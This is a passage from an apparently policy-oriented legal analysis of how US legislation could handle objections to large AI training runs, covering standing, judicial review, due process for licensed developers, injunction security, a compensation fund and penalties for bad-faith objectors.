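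One proposal is for Congress to exempt AI rules from most rulemaking procedures. This would help the agency keep up with new training methods, but it would also remove the public comment period, when an outsider could point out that a draft rule on monitoring does not address tests. Congress could instead let urgent rules take effect at once and require the agency to answer comments afterwards.

### What a statute could add

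| Obstacle in court today | What a statute could provide | What would still be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The objector has no standing | An express right to sue for designated groups | Federal courts would still require an injury |
| The regulator does nothing | A duty to decide with reasons, and review by a court | Judges would defer to the regulator on the science |
| The case outlasts the run | Deadlines for the regulator and a faster appeal | Judges would have less time to understand the evidence |

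Congress can decide who may sue, but it cannot remove the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff show an injury. The Ninth Circuit held in Wagner's case that this requirement applies even to someone who complains about a skipped procedure. A statute could make the requirement easier to meet by giving designated groups a right to certain documents, because courts have sometimes accepted the denial of information as an injury. It could also send appeals to a panel inside the government, where the requirement does not apply.

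Judges rarely review a regulator's decision to do nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that they generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law unless a statute gives them a standard to apply. But in *Public Citizen v. Heckler* (1986), a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that the Food and Drug Administration could not ignore its own findings about unpasteurised milk. A law on AI training could give judges that standard by listing what the regulator must find before it allows a run.

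The groups in the Berkeley case waited eight months for their injunction and another nine for the appeal ruling. At that speed, a suit filed on the day pre-training began would produce an injunction only after the 174-day run had finished. A statute could set the regulator a deadline and also require the court to hear any appeal ahead of other cases.

### Protection for developers

The Constitution requires fair procedures (due process) before the government takes away someone's property or a similar interest. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has such an interest in a model that does not exist yet, though the money the developer has already spent might support a claim.

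A developer has a stronger legal position once it holds a licence. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver was likely to be liable. By the same reasoning, a developer halfway through a licensed run could probably demand a hearing before the regulator stopped it. In an emergency the government can act first and hold the hearing later, as courts have allowed when officials seize diseased food. Mark and Scher suggest that licences should expire unless renewed, so that developers do not gain a permanent entitlement.

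Compensation is less settled. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public use. Mark and Scher note that this might apply to restrictions on releasing a model, but they do not analyse it. In ordinary federal cases, a plaintiff who obtains a preliminary injunction must normally provide security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. A university researcher could never guarantee the $144 million that a 30-day hold would cost in the earlier example, though judges often reduce the security to a token sum for public-interest groups.

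A fund that all developers pay into could cover such losses instead. In the earlier calculation, a second check left about ten wrongly upheld objections per 1,000 planned runs. If developers start ten large runs a year, that is one wrongful hold every ten years. The fund would need an average of $14.4 million a year, or $1.44 million per run, which is less than 0.2% of the roughly $835 million of chip time that pre-training uses in the example. The fund should pay only if the hold was unreasonable on the evidence available at the time. If it paid whenever a delayed run later proved harmless, it would pay for nearly every successful precaution.

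Objectors should be liable for bad faith but not for honest mistakes, since few researchers would risk bankruptcy over a forecast. US competition law draws a similar line. It protects a company that petitions the government, even to hurt a rival, unless the petition is baseless and the company is merely using the process to interfere with the rival's business. A training law could fine anyone who knowingly files false facts or hides that a competitor paid them, and remove their accreditation. It should also make the competitor pay for the delay, because a researcher hired to file a false objection may have no money to recover.
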